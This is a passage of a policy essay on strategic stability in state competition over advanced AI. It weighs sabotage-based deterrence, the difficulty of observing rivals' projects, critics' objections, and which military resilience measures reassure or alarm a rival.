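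The plan also depends on knowing what rivals are building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed comparatively little computing. Counting chips would miss such an advance, and could also cause false alarms when a country is only building an ordinary cloud service. Suppose one of 20 large projects is a real bid for superintelligence, and spies have a 90% chance of flagging it and a 10% chance of flagging each harmless project. On average, about two-thirds of the flagged projects would be harmless, and a state that expects to be attacked by mistake has a reason to attack first.

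Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. The state loses its project whether it stops or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that early, limited sabotage would still slow the state down and make it spend money on protection. Continuing also risks the loss of data centres worth billions, so sabotage could leave the state worse off than stopping would. But this reply is weaker for a state that believes its rival will win unless it continues.

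Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and his colleague Oscar Delaney question whether one country could get so far ahead, given that China and the United States are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI systems that do AI research without people could turn a short lead into a decisive one, and they would treat such research as a reason for sabotage. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that this research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are for months to years. Even then, a lab may hand its research over to AI gradually, with no obvious day on which a rival should act.

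Two later proposals would make AI competition safer without relying on sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. These proposals fit Schneider's argument better, though a rival might wonder whether a country protecting its AI industry so well is preparing to use it.

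### Which protections calm a rival?

| Measure | Effect on the gain from a first strike | How a rival may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular practice without AI | Reduces it by limiting what the victim loses | Ordinary training |
| Several sites with different software and suppliers | Reduces it by making success less likely | Ordinary in peacetime, alarming if done suddenly in a crisis |
| Burial and air defence | Reduces it, at least for a while | Possible preparation for war or for a bid to dominate AI |
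| Hosting in a neutral country | Adds the cost of making a new enemy | An attempt to hide behind the host |
| Letting local commanders or software launch nuclear weapons | Reduces it by making retaliation more certain | A higher state of alert and a greater risk of accidents |

Training to operate without AI is the safest choice because it makes a force harder to paralyse without making it more able to attack. It also helps whether bombs, hackers or jamming disable the AI. Spreading out the servers is nearly as good if the force does it gradually. If hundreds of trucks start moving servers during a dispute over Taiwan, a rival may reasonably conclude that an attack is days away and strike before the move is complete.

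Some measures that a force considers defensive will alarm a rival whenever they happen. For example, spies may break into a foreign military network to get early warning of an attack, but the same access would let them disable the network. The victim cannot tell which they intend, as with the Chinese hackers in American infrastructure.

A fallback discourages an attack only if the enemy believes the fallback works. A force could invite foreign observers to an exercise in which a headquarters loses its AI and keeps fighting, without showing them where the backup servers are.
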